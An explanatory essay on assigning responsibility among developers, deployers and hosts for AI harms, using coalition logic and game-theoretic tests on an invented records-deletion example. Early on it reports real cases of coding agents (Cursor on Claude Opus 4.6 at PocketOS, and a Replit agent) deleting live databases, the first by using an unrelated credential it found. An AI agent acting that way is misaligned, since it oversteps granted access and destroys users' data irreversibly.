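# Which groups could have prevented a harm caused by AI, and what follows for blame

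## The question and a worked example

Researchers who study group responsibility for AI harms try to work out which people and organisations could together have stopped a harm that none of them could have stopped alone. They use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and coalition logic, a formal language for stating what a group can bring about. Once they have identified such a group, the harder moral and legal question is whether its ability to prevent the harm is any reason to blame its members or make them pay.

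### Several parties behind one harm

An AI system in everyday use usually depends on a chain of organisations. The developer builds it, the deployer puts it to use, and a host, often a cloud company, runs the computers and databases that it acts on. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes chains with several deployers, some working in sequence and some in parallel, where no single organisation understands or controls the whole system.

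The EU's AI Act divides the chain a little differently. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), it treats the company that supplies a general-purpose model, the company that builds a system on it and the deployer as separate parties. The system builder relies on the model supplier for information about the model's limits. Some dangers are also easier for the model supplier to deal with. For example, if a model tends to reproduce sensitive training data, its supplier can fix that more reliably than downstream companies can with their own filters.

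Incident records show the same division of labour. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from 2016 to 2026 and identified the organisation or organisations that had provided or deployed the system in each. They call these organisations "AI actors" and hold that they are the ones who can prevent harm, while "AI subjects" suffer it. Their coding has no category for a host that neither provided nor deployed the AI system, even if that host held the only spare copy of the data.

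Cloud hosts can matter a great deal, as a case from April 2026 shows. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, was using the coding agent Cursor, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent hit a credential problem in a test environment, found an access token (a digital key) in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a block of storage at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. That storage held the live customer database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, reported that the backups were deleted too.

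*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for the host, Railway, explains what made this possible. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offered tokens with narrower access, but Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which one to pick. A deletion ordered through Railway's programming interface took effect at once, with no way to undo it, while the same deletion on its dashboard could be undone within 48 hours. Railway kept off-site backups for disasters, and it recovered the data. It then extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

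PocketOS could have kept a token with narrower permissions, Railway could have delayed the deletion, and the makers of the agent could have had it stop and ask. Crane says that PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules. The delay alone might have been enough, but only if somebody at PocketOS noticed within two days. PocketOS was both an actor, because it had deployed the agent, and a subject, because it lost its data. Some of its customers could not find bookings for people who had come to collect a car.

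An earlier case led to repairs at a different point in the chain. In July 2025 an agent developed by the company Replit deleted data from a user's live database. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, improving its system for rolling back changes, and starting work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

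People could name different parties as responsible for the PocketOS deletion without disagreeing, because "responsible" has several meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four of them, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

A party is causally responsible if it was a cause of the harm, even if it was not the only cause or the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory known as NESS, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, something is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without it. A party is morally responsible if it is to blame, or more exactly if it is the author of what happened or open to moral sanction for it. It is legally liable if it is exposed to a legal sanction. The fourth meaning, role-responsibility,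 covers the tasks and duties that go with a position. It usually concerns what someone should do in the future, so calling an engineer "responsible for backups" does not imply that the engineer has done anything wrong.

These are easy to confuse. When Railway put a delay on deletions, it took on a task concerning future deletions, but that doesn't establish whether it was to blame for the one in April or owed PocketOS money. Porter and colleagues take causal responsibility to be necessary for both blame and legal liability. It is not sufficient, and most of the difficulty is in working out what else is required.

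### Two problems called the responsibility gap

Writers on AI use the phrase "responsibility gap" for two different problems. In the first, a machine made the decision, but a machine can't be to blame. The standard reference is Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which discusses machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. Traditionally, Matthias writes, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer for one that doesn't. But suppose a lift adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor, so that the executive misses an important meeting. The operator gave no such command, and the manufacturer built a sound learning system and could not have predicted this result, so nobody had enough control to be responsible for it.

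*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) lists Matthias among writers concerned with deciders that lack moral agency, such as children, animals and many AI systems. This description fits Matthias slightly loosely, because his argument starts from people's loss of control and would hold whatever the moral standing of the machines.

The second problem can arise without a machine, among competent adults, when several parties share a decision in such a way that none of them is individually responsible for the result. Naumov and Tao describe a dean who hands an unpopular decision to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No member can settle a majority vote alone, so on their definition no member is individually responsible for what the committee decides. The dean, who could have made the decision personally, is still responsible.

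Tests of group power address this second problem, also called a responsibility void. Definitions vary slightly. Naumov and Tao require only that no single party is responsible for the outcome, while *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026), a study of agents that get in one another's way, also requires that the group is responsible. The paper also warns against the opposite mistake, a "glut", in which one fills the gap by blaming everyone involved.

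### Being able to do otherwise

To say that no individual is responsible, we need a test for when an individual would be. The usual starting point is the old principle that a person is morally responsible for an act only if that person could have acted differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) traces excuses such as "I had no choice" and "it was unavoidable" to this principle. Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) named the principle in order to attack it. It describes a man who does by his own choice exactly what a hidden onlooker would otherwise have forced him to do. The man had no alternative, but he seems no less responsible for that.

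Computer scientists have still built on the principle, and they state it in the vocabulary of games. A *game* here is any situation in which several parties make choices and the result depends on all of them, even if the parties aren't competing or don't know that there is a game. Each party has a list of possible *actions*, and the actions they take together determine the *outcome*. A *strategy* is a plan that fixes what a party does in every situation where it has to act. If each party acts only once, without seeing what the others do, a strategy is just a choice of one action. A *coalition* is any set of parties, whether or not they have ever met or agreed to anything.

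*Responsible Mechanism Design* (Naumov, 2026) illustrates these terms with a pair of traffic cases. Two self-driving cars approach a crossing, and each can slow down or keep its speed. They collide only if car *a*, which is farther away, keeps its speed while car *b* slows down. Either car can prevent the collision on its own, *a* by slowing down and *b* by keeping its speed. If they collide, Naumov calls both counterfactually responsible, meaning that the harm happened although each had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the other did.

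Naumov then replaces the cars with lorries, which are longer. The lorries get through safely only if *a* slows down and *b* keeps its speed. Neither can ensure this alone, so neither is counterfactually responsible if they collide.

This definition differs from the principle in two ways. Under the principle, a person can be blamed only if they could have acted differently, but that alone does not make them blameworthy. Naumov treats the ability to prevent the harm as sufficient as well as necessary, so a party that had a preventing strategy and did not use it counts as responsible regardless of what it knew or intended. Second, the principle concerns a person's own act, whereas the definition concerns the outcome, and this difference matters more when many parties are behind a harm. Lorry *a* could have acted differently, but it could not ensure that doing so would help.

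### The records example

An invented case has the same difficulty as the lorries, with one more party. An AI agent is going to delete a company's customer records, and three parties can each take a precaution. The deployer, P, can assign a staff member to oversee the agent. The developer, D, can build in a prompt that asks for confirmation before a deletion. The host, H, can keep a separate backup. The records survive only if P assigns someone and either D builds the prompt or H keeps the backup.

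The rule is less artificial than it looks. A confirmation prompt helps only if someone is there to answer "no", and a backup helps only if someone notices the loss before the host deletes old copies. An overseer with neither a prompt to refuse nor a backup to restore can't prevent or reverse the loss.

Each of the three parties chooses once between two options, without knowing what the other two have chosen. The agent is not one of the parties, and its behaviour is treated as fixed until the question of its own standing comes up. There are therefore eight combinations of choices, three of which avoid the loss.

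| P assigns an overseer | D builds the prompt | H keeps a backup | Customer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | **saved** |
| yes | yes | no | **saved** |
| yes | no | yes | **saved** |
| yes | no | no | lost |
| no | yes | yes | lost |
| no | yes | no | lost |
| no | no | yes | lost |
| no | no | no | lost (the main case) |

In the main case, shown in the bottom row, nobody acts and the records are lost. D can point out that a prompt would have changed nothing, since P had nobody there to answer it. H can say the same about a backup, and P can reply that an overseer would have had nothing to work with. Each of them is right, because changing only one party's choice leads to another row in which the records are lost.

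None of the three had a strategy that would have saved the records whatever the other two did. None of them is therefore counterfactually responsible, and on that test the loss falls into the gap. But P and D could have saved the records together, and so could P and H. A formal test has to identify this kind of joint power.

The NESS test for causes gives a very different result. It counts an omission as a cause if the omission was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the loss of the records. P's failure to assign anyone was sufficient by itself. D's and H's failures were sufficient together, but neither was sufficient without the other. An investigator asking what contributed to the loss would therefore name all three parties, even though none of them could have ruled it out alone.

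However, P acts in every row where the records are saved, whereas either D or H can take the other's place. Anyone dividing the blame has to decide how much this difference should matter.

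## Testing whether a group could have prevented the harm

With three parties, a reader can see which groups could have saved the customer records. Ten parties form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one, which is too many to check by eye. A test that works for any number of parties needs an exact definition of what a group has the power to do.

### Power over an outcome

The usual definition comes from coalition logic. Pauly's *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002) starts from a weakness in simpler logics of action, which list what each party can bring about as if it acted alone. If party 1 can bring about one state of the world and party 2 another, the list does not determine what happens when both act at once.

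Pauly therefore assigns an outcome to every full combination of actions, one action per party. A coalition C is *effective* for a set of outcomes X if it can guarantee that the outcome will lie in X. Written out in full:

> C has a joint action such that, for every joint action of the parties outside C, the resulting outcome is in X.

If X is the set of outcomes in which a statement φ is true, Pauly writes [C]φ to mean that the coalition C can force the outcome to be in X. To do this, C must choose one joint action that works whatever the others do. A result that depends on the others' help doesn't count, even if they are careless rather than hostile.

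In the records example there are two things a coalition might be able to guarantee, the survival of the records and their loss.

| Coalition | Can guarantee survival | Can guarantee the loss |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | no | no |
| {P} | no | **yes** |
| {D} | no | no |
| {H} | no | no |
| {P, D} | **yes** | yes |
| {P, H} | **yes** | yes |
| {D, H} | no | **yes** |
| {P, D, H} | yes | yes |

Logicians call a complete list of this sort an effectivity function, and some recent work, such as *Beyond Ability* (2026), builds its models directly from one.

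No single party can guarantee that the records survive. The full group can, but it could still do so without either D or H, so it is not minimal. The minimal coalitions that can guarantee survival are {P, D} and {P, H}. The minimal coalitions that can guarantee the loss are {P}, which can assign nobody, and {D, H}. Bold type marks the minimal coalitions in each column.

The two columns mirror each other because a coalition can save the records exactly when the parties outside it cannot guarantee the loss. For example, {P, D} can save them because H alone cannot guarantee the loss, but {D, H} cannot save them because P alone can guarantee it. Every preventing coalition therefore includes at least one member of every set able to guarantee the loss, which here means P and at least one of D and H.

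In any game, if C can prevent the harm, the rest cannot guarantee it, since both can't succeed. But this mirroring can fail in the other direction, because the rest may be unable to guarantee the harm even when C cannot prevent it. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) gives an example in which two players independently choose heads or tails, and the bad event is a mismatch. Neither player can prevent a mismatch or guarantee one. This doesn't happen in the records example, because taking a precaution never does damage, whatever the others choose.

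Pauly's models also rest on three assumptions, which *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) identifies and then drops: every coalition always has some joint action available, separate coalitions can always carry out their actions at the same time, and each full combination of actions has exactly one outcome. The rule in the records example guarantees all three, but a real deployment may not meet them. If D and H both meant to hire the same contractor, either could take its precaution, but perhaps not both. And if a confirmation prompt sometimes fails to appear, the same choices can lead to two different outcomes.

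### From power to blame

In *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Tao (2018) hold a group responsible for a harm only if the harm happened and the group could have prevented it. They introduce this idea with a case from California in 2018, in which a four-year-old boy accidentally shot and killed his two-year-old cousin, and police arrested her grandfather. On their account, the grandfather had done nothing that made the death certain, but he could have prevented it by putting the gun in a safe place. Leaving the gun out might have caused no harm, so Naumov and Tao let the same actions lead to more than one outcome.

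They call a complete run of events, meaning everyone's actions plus the outcome, a *play*. A coalition C is blameworthy for a statement φ in a given play if

1. φ is true in that play, and
2. C has a joint action such that φ is false in every play in which C takes it.

They write this as B_C φ. For a one-member coalition, it is the counterfactual responsibility that Naumov applied to the self-driving cars. Knowledge and intention play no part in either definition, so the word "blameworthy" implies more than B_C φ means.

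Naumov and Tao then give eight axioms for reasoning about blameworthiness, some of which use a second symbol, N φ, for "φ is true in every play". They prove that the axioms are sound and complete, meaning that a statement can be derived from them if and only if it holds in all such games. Four of the eight matter for group responsibility.

**None to Blame** is written ¬B_∅ φ, where ∅ is the coalition with no members. This coalition's only joint action is to do nothing. That is compatible with every play, including the one in which φ came true, so the coalition can't prevent anything.

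**Joint Responsibility** concerns two coalitions, C and E, with no members in common. Suppose C is blameworthy for φ in at least one play, and E is blameworthy for ψ in at least one play, which may be a different one. Then in any play where φ or ψ is true, C and E together are blameworthy for "φ or ψ". In symbols, with U for the union of C and E and ¬N¬ for "in at least one play":

> (¬N¬B_C φ ∧ ¬N¬B_E ψ) → (φ ∨ ψ → B_U (φ ∨ ψ))

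This is because C has a plan that rules out φ and E has a plan that rules out ψ. Since they share no members, they can carry out both plans at once. Pauly's logic has a similar principle that if two separate coalitions can each secure a result, they can secure both results together.

The records example shows how this axiom applies. Let φ be "P assigned no overseer" and ψ be "there was neither a prompt nor a backup". The records are lost exactly when at least one of these is true. P alone can rule out φ, and D alone can rule out ψ, so {P, D} is blameworthy for the loss. The same argument with H in place of D shows that {P, H} is also blameworthy. Each pair can prevent the loss, though neither member can do so alone, because each member controls only one of the two conditions.

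**Monotonicity** is the principle that B_C φ → B_E φ whenever E contains all the members of C. It holds because C's part of the plan is enough to prevent the harm, whatever the extra members do.

**Fairness** is B_C φ → N(φ → B_C φ). If a coalition is blameworthy for φ in one play, it is blameworthy for φ in every play in which φ is true. This holds because the second condition in the definition concerns what C could have done, which is the same in every play of the game.

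Monotonicity and Fairness both have awkward consequences. Because the axioms are sound, anyone who rejects either one must also reject the definition.

### Members who add nothing

Suppose P also employs an accountancy firm, Q, which can take no precautions and has no influence on the records. By Monotonicity, {P, D, Q} is blameworthy for the loss, and so is any larger group that includes P and D.

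Naumov and Tao deliberately accept this. They cite a headline that blamed millennials for the decline of American cheese, which nobody takes to mean that no millennial likes cheese. That is a fair point about how people use the word "blame", but it is little help to an investigator deciding whom to interview.

We can fix this by counting only minimal preventing coalitions, which are groups that could have prevented the harm but could not have done so without every one of their members. Q belongs to none of these, since any coalition that can save the records with Q can also save them without Q. D and H each belong to one, so this restriction does not exclude them.

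*Coalitional Responsibility in Strategic Settings* (Bulling and Dastani, 2013) contains an early version of this idea. It calls a minimal preventing coalition "weakly responsible" and reserves "responsible" for a preventing coalition contained in every other preventing coalition. There can be at most one such coalition. In the records example, {P, D} and {P, H} are both weakly responsible, but no coalition is responsible in the stronger sense because neither pair contains the other.

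Bulling and Dastani also define a "most responsible coalition", made up of the parties that belong to every minimal preventing coalition. Here it is {P}, which matches the fact that P acts in every case where the records survive. But {P} is not itself a preventing coalition, because P cannot save the records alone. Being "most responsible" therefore does not mean being able to prevent the harm.

Minimality has its own limits, as an example from Bulling and Dastani shows. Two drivers will crash if both of them drive, unless a relative of the second driver poisons that driver first. Each of the three can prevent the crash alone, so each is a minimal preventing coalition. Minimality therefore treats the relative, who poisoned nobody, the same as the two people who drove. Bulling and Dastani say explicitly that their notion has no moral content. Minimality removes parties that could contribute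 nothing to prevention, but it keeps those whose contribution would have been outrageous or far too expensive.

To check whether a coalition is minimal, Baier and colleagues test whether it can prevent the harm, then test it again with each member removed in turn. If it loses that power every time, no smaller group inside it can prevent the harm either. A coalition of ten therefore needs 11 tests instead of 1,024, and the time for each test grows only polynomially with the size of the game. Finding every minimal coalition can still take a long search.

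### Members who did their part

Suppose D builds the confirmation prompt, but P assigns nobody and H keeps no backup, and the records are lost. Fairness implies that {P, D} is as blameworthy as it was when neither P nor D did anything, even if we require minimality.

This is defensible as a statement about the pair, since P and D had a plan that would have saved the records and the pair did not carry it out. But it doesn't justify any conclusion about D, which did everything the plan required of it. So the test needs a further condition about what the members did.

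Bulling and Dastani suggest a way to find which member of a coalition is at fault. An investigator gathers evidence about some parties' actions, deletes from the game every combination of actions that conflicts with the evidence, and checks whether the coalition has lost its power to prevent the harm. If it has, one of its members gave up that power. {P, D} loses its power when the evidence is that P assigned nobody, but keeps it when the evidence is that D built the prompt. The fault within the pair is therefore P's.

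The formal definition doesn't quite give this result. It tests whether the coalition is still a *minimal* preventing coalition after the deletion. Once the prompt is taken as given, P can save the records alone, so {P, D} is no longer minimal, and D's precaution counts as evidence against the pair. The informal explanation avoids this problem because it tests only whether the pair has lost its power.

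Causal backward responsibility, as Baier and colleagues define it, also clears D. A coalition passes their test if it could have avoided the harm by behaving differently while everyone outside it behaved as they actually did. They count only the minimal coalitions that pass. Given D's prompt, P could have saved the records by assigning someone, so {P} passes, and {P, D} is excluded because it contains {P}.

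The test also no longer picks out any group that includes H, which is more debatable. H kept no backup in the main case either, and there the test picks out {P, H} as well as {P, D}. The only difference here is that D built a prompt, which H knew nothing about. Bulling and Dastani's approach still includes H, because evidence of H's omission is enough to deprive {P, H} of its power.

The better treatment of H depends on the purpose of the test. D's prompt made H's backup unnecessary, so an investigator asking what would have changed the outcome can ignore H. But if the aim is to judge H's conduct, it seems wrong for H to escape because D was diligent, and the insensitivity of Fairness looks more like an advantage. D took its precaution, so the same doubt doesn't arise about D.

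When we hold others' conduct fixed, we also assume foresight that a coalition may not have had. In the coin game, each player could have avoided the mismatch by choosing the other side, so each passes the causal test, although neither could have known which side would match the other player's. We therefore need to assess separately what the parties knew.

### Four tests on the same facts

Baier and colleagues prove that, for a single party, their causal test coincides with the old *but-for* test, under which a party's conduct is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, everything else staying the same. Unlike the counterfactual test for an individual, the causal test depends only on whether acting differently would have prevented the harm given what the others in fact did.

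*Seeing to it* concerns the power to guarantee a harm rather than prevent it. On Naumov's definition, a party is responsible in this sense if its action guaranteed the harm no matter what the others did. If both lorries in the traffic example had slowed down, lorry *b* would be responsible for seeing to the collision, because its slowing down made a collision certain. Lorry *a* would not be, because the only way to avoid a collision was for lorry *a* to slow down and lorry *b* not to.

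The fourth test is NESS, which appeared in the main case. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, Richard Wright proposed it in 1985, building on work by Hart and Honoré and by Mackie. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) objects that the test never defines "sufficient".

In a game, we can call a set of actions sufficient for a harm if the harm follows whatever the remaining parties do. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this idea to hold a party responsible if it belongs to a coalition whose chosen strategies guarantee the outcome, but the other members' strategies alone do not.

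Applied to individual parties in the five cases where the records are lost, the tests give these results:

| Who took a precaution | Counterfactual | But-for | Seeing to it | NESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody (the main case) | nobody | nobody | P | P, D and H |
| D only | nobody | P | P | P |
| H only | nobody | P | P | P |
| D and H | nobody | P | P | P |
| P only | nobody | D and H | nobody | D and H |

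In the main case, no single party's failure is a but-for cause of the harm, because every party failed. If D had built the prompt, P's failure would have been a but-for cause. Under this test, a party's position improves when the others behave worse. That is a poor property in a test for blame, and it is the usual reason for preferring a test like NESS.

When applied to individuals, the "seeing to it" test identifies only P, whose failure was enough by itself to guarantee the harm. It misses that D and H together also guaranteed the harm, though neither did so alone.

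NESS identifies all three in the main case, as before. Where D built the prompt, it excludes D without an extra condition. Its weakness is that it treats P, who was sufficient alone, the same as D and H, who were sufficient only together.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* explains its NESS definition by saying that a change in the party's strategy could have prevented the outcome. In the main case, a change in D's strategy could have done so only if P had changed too, so the NESS result doesn't show that D could have prevented the outcome alone.

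Naumov gives an example with the same structure, borrowed from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Three factories hold 20, 10 and 10 kilograms of a pollutant, and dumping 15 kilograms or more in a river kills the fish. The fish die if the large factory dumps its waste or if both small ones do, so the large factory is in P's position. If only the small factories dump, no individual factory is responsible under either the counterfactual test or seeing to it, as in the last row of the table.

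All of these verdicts also depend on which people the model includes. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) says that a definition of causation can only show that A caused B *in a given model*. For instance, a model of someone's lung cancer cannot identify smoking as a cause if it has no variable for smoking.

In the records example, suppose an investigator forgets the host and treats the lack of a backup as fixed. The records then survive only if P and D both act, so {P, D} is the only minimal preventing coalition. D's failure alone now guarantees the loss, so D has seen to it just as P has. D looks worse, although D did nothing different. Incident databases that record developers and deployers but not hosts make this mistake more likely.

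### Power and actual causation

Tests of power can overlook who actually did the damage, which most people would think important. In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later.

The two throwers had the same power to save the bottle. Neither could have saved it alone, but together they could have, by not throwing. Each throw was enough to guarantee that the bottle would break, so neither was a but-for cause, even though Suzy's stone was the one that broke it.

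The definition of *actual causation* by Halpern and Judea Pearl captures this difference. As Baier and colleagues describe it, the definition uses the case where Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's stone still fails to hit. The bottle would then have survived, so Suzy's throw was a cause, and Billy's was not. In the comparison in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), Billy gets no responsibility on the Halpern-style measure but as much as Suzy on the causal test of Baier and colleagues.

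Baier and colleagues defend their own answer by objecting that "Billy's stone doesn't hit" is not a choice anybody could have made. They also replace the children with two assassins who shoot the same person at the same time, each unaware of the other. Even if physics determines which bullet gets there first, we would hold both responsible. This is convincing about blame but less so about causation, since we can hold both assassins responsible and still want to know whose bullet killed the victim.

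Karimian, Khan and Lespérance (2026) combine the two ideas in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*. They ask both whether a coalition helped to cause the harm and whether it could have avoided it.

The causal analysis starts at the step where the harm occurred and works back through the earlier steps that made it possible. At each step, it replaces some parties' moves with a "wait" move that has no effect, and keeps a smallest set of moves that still produces the result. Linking these sets gives a causal chain, and there may be several.

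In their version of the bottle story, Suzy's stones are small, so she needs two throws to break the bottle, while Billy can break it with one large stone. Suppose Suzy throws once, and then she and Billy throw at the same moment. The method finds two chains. In one, Suzy picks up her stones and throws twice. In the other, Billy picks up his stone and throws once. Neither chain includes both final throws, because by then either one was enough. If Suzy's second throw breaks the bottle before Billy throws, his throw is not in any chain.

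The strategic part is whether the coalition had another strategy that would have avoided the harm, given the strategies the others were following. Karimian and colleagues use an attempted murder to show that one part of the test can hold without the other. Two killers each add half a lethal dose of poison to a drink, a waiter serves it, and a guard who could have intervened does nothing. If the waiter had not served the drink, one of the killers would have.

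Only the killers, as a pair, pass both tests and so have what Karimian and colleagues call combined responsibility. The waiter helped to cause the attempt but could not have prevented it, because the killer would have stepped in. The guard could have prevented it but did nothing to cause it.

That looks like the right answer, but the waiter is cleared because the killer had a backup plan, not because the waiter didn't know about the poison. Without the plan, refusing to serve the drink would have prevented the attempt, and a waiter who suspected nothing would have passed both tests. Karimian and colleagues list knowledge and intention among the things their framework still leaves out.

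The guard is the more important case for AI systems, because most safeguards fail by not intervening. Karimian and colleagues hold that doing nothing is not an actual cause. In the main case of the records example, P, D and H all did nothing, so on this view no coalition of them has combined responsibility for the loss. Only the AI agent acted, and the example does not yet count it as a party. Under NESS, a missing backup counts as a cause in the same way as a factory's dumped waste, so P, D and H all still count as causes.

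Karimian and colleagues suggest that obligations might help distinguish between bystanders. A daycare worker who ignores a child in trouble should be judged more responsible than passers-by who do the same. If P had a contractual duty to oversee the agent and H had no duty to keep a backup, that difference would distinguish their two omissions, which none of these tests can separate by kind.

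## Harms that develop over several decisions

So far P, D and H have each chosen once, without seeing what the others did. In practice a developer usually finishes its product before a customer uses it, and the customer can learn something about the product. Acting later can give a party more power, because it can fit its choice to what has already happened.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of a salsa team. Ann, Bob and Charles must send a woman and a man in matching costumes to an opening ceremony, and each owns a red, a white and a blue costume. They don't coordinate and turn up in three different colours, so the organisers disqualify them. None of the three could have guaranteed a match. But if Ann dresses first and the men see her choice, Bob and Charles can each match her, so both are counterfactually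 responsible for the disqualification. This is *diffusion*, in which several parties are individually responsible for the same harm. If the men dress first, Ann can match either of them, and she alone is responsible.

Acting in sequence can in this way give a party the power to prevent a harm, but it can't take that power away. A party that could prevent the harm without seeing the others' moves can do the same thing after seeing them. As Jiang and Naumov point out, any diffusion that exists when everyone acts at once therefore remains when they act in sequence, whatever the order.

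### Power at some point on the path

We can draw a game with several steps as a tree. Each branching point is one party's turn, each branch is an action that party can take, and each end point is an outcome. One run of events is a path from the root to an end point.

*Alternating-time temporal logic*, or ATL, extends coalition logic to such sequences. Pauly's [C]φ concerns a single round of choices. ATL also has formulas for what a coalition can keep true indefinitely, and for what it can keep true until something else happens. The most useful one here is

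> ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ □ ¬φ

which means that C has a strategy that keeps φ false from now on, whatever the others do.

*Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) defines responsibility for a harm φ that has already happened. A coalition is responsible if, at some point in the actual course of events, it had a strategy to avoid φ, and no smaller group within it ever had one. A strategy that the coalition would have had only if events had gone differently doesn't count.

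They apply the rule to an old puzzle about a traveller in the desert. One enemy poisons the water in the traveller's canteen, a second enemy later empties the canteen, and the traveller dies of thirst. The first enemy could have left the water alone, but the second might still have emptied the canteen. By the time the second enemy acted, the water was poisonous, so leaving it there would not have saved the traveller. Neither enemy alone had a preventing strategy at any point, but together they had one at the start, so under the rule the pair is responsible.

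### The records example in order

Suppose D acts first, then H, then P, and each sees the earlier choices. If D builds the prompt and P then assigns no overseer, P alone is responsible for the loss, because P could have saved the records by assigning one.

Now suppose the order is P, D, H. P assigns an overseer, but D builds no prompt and H keeps no backup. D and H could each have guaranteed the records' survival when their turn came, D by building the prompt and H by keeping a backup. Both are responsible, so this order produces diffusion.

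The table gives the individually responsible parties in each of the five cases where the records are lost, with a third order for comparison.

| Who took a precaution | Order D, H, P | Order P, D, H | Order D, P, H |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody (the main case) | nobody | nobody | nobody |
| D only | P | nobody | P |
| H only | P | nobody | nobody |
| D and H | P | nobody | P |
| P only | nobody | D and H | H |

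In the main case, no individual is responsible, whatever order the parties act in. A party can guarantee on its turn that the records survive only if earlier parties have already done everything else that is needed, and here they have done none of it. The pairs {P, D} and {P, H} could each have saved the records from the start, so both pairs are responsible in every order.

Naumov and Tao's Fairness principle, that a coalition's blame for a harm doesn't vary from one play to another, no longer holds. For example, when P acts last, it is responsible if D built the prompt but not if D and H both did nothing.

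This gives some protection to members who did their part. Once D has built the prompt, P can save the records alone, so {P, D} is no longer minimal and is excluded. Yazdanpanah and colleagues define minimality this way, over the whole path. Their definition gives a better answer than their ATL formula, which is looser because it compares groups only at a single point. At the start neither P nor D could have saved the records alone, so {P, D} would still satisfy the formula, and D would be in a responsible coalition despite having built the prompt.

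### When order does not help

*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2024) discusses a real procedure with the same difficulty. In 1984 a Montana court sentenced Barry Beach to 100 years in prison without parole for murder. Thirty years later, his lawyer petitioned for executive clemency. Under Montana's rules, a state board had to recommend clemency before the governor could grant it.

If the board recommends clemency and the governor refuses, the governor is counterfactually responsible for Beach staying in prison. If the board denies the petition, nobody is. The governor never got to decide, and the board could not have ensured Beach's release because the governor might have refused. Reversing the order only swaps their roles. When two parties must both agree, the one that decides first is not counterfactually responsible if it refuses.

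Shi agrees that the board saw to it that Beach stayed in prison, but has to adapt the idea of "seeing to it" to a sequence of moves. A party is responsible for seeing to an outcome if it could guarantee the outcome from the start, kept that power throughout, and made the move that removed the last chance of any other outcome. The board meets all three conditions. Shi also proves that in a game with only two parties who see every earlier move, at least one of them is responsible in one of the two senses, unless the outcome was inevitable from the start.

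This is no longer true with three parties. In December 2014, the Montana House took up a bill that would let the governor grant clemency whatever the board decided. Beach would then go free only if the governor granted clemency and either the legislature passed the bill or the board recommended release. This is the same rule as in the records example, with the governor in P's position.

If the legislature rejects the bill and the board then denies the petition, nobody is responsible in either sense. The board removed the last chance of release, but it could not have guaranteed that Beach would stay in prison, because the legislature could have bypassed the board.

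The main case of the records example has the same result if D, H and P act in that order. H's omission makes the loss certain, but H could not have guaranteed the loss at the start. P could have, but the loss is already certain by the time P acts. When all three chose at once, P at least counted as seeing to the loss, so adding an order makes the gap worse here.

In Montana this did not happen. The House approved the bill in January 2015, and the governor granted Beach clemency that November.

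### Looking forward and looking back

A risk assessor asks in advance who could prevent a harm, while an investigator asks afterwards who could have prevented it. Baier and colleagues define one notion for the assessor's question and two for the investigator's.

A coalition is *forward responsible* if it is a minimal preventing coalition at the start of the game. It has *strategic backward responsibility* for a particular path that ended in harm if it is a minimal coalition that, at some point on that path, could still have ruled out the harm given what it knew. *Causal backward responsibility* is a version of the but-for test that ignores what the coalition knew.

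Their main theorem connects the forward notion with the strategic backward one:

In a game of perfect recall, a coalition is forward responsible for a harm if and only if it contains a strategically backward responsible coalition for every path that ends in the harm, and no smaller coalition inside it does.

*Perfect recall* means that no party forgets what it has seen or done. Baier and colleagues also assume that members of a coalition share what they know, so that the coalition acts like one player with a perfect memory.

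To see why the theorem holds, suppose that every path to the harm includes a point where C could still have stopped it. C can then rule out the harm by planning in advance to stop it at the first such point it reaches. Perfect recall ensures that the plan's instructions for different points never conflict. Without shared knowledge, the theorem can fail. Baier and colleagues describe a game in which player 3 must know what has happened to pick the right action, but only player 2 knows.

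The pair {P, D} passes this test in the order D, H, P. If at least one of D and H took a precaution and P assigned nobody, P alone is responsible, and P is in the pair. If neither D nor H did, the pair is responsible. P alone fails the test because it is not responsible on the paths where D and H did nothing. So an investigator who finds that P could have prevented one loss can't conclude that P could prevent such losses in general.

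Baier and colleagues also prove that their polynomial-time check of a given coalition works for all three notions. But twenty yes-or-no decisions in a row already give the game tree more than a million end points, so someone still has to choose which decisions to leave out.

### Influence on later decisions

When parties act in turn, a strategy can include reactions to what earlier parties did. So even though the causal notion holds the other parties' strategies fixed, changing an early party's action can change what later parties do.

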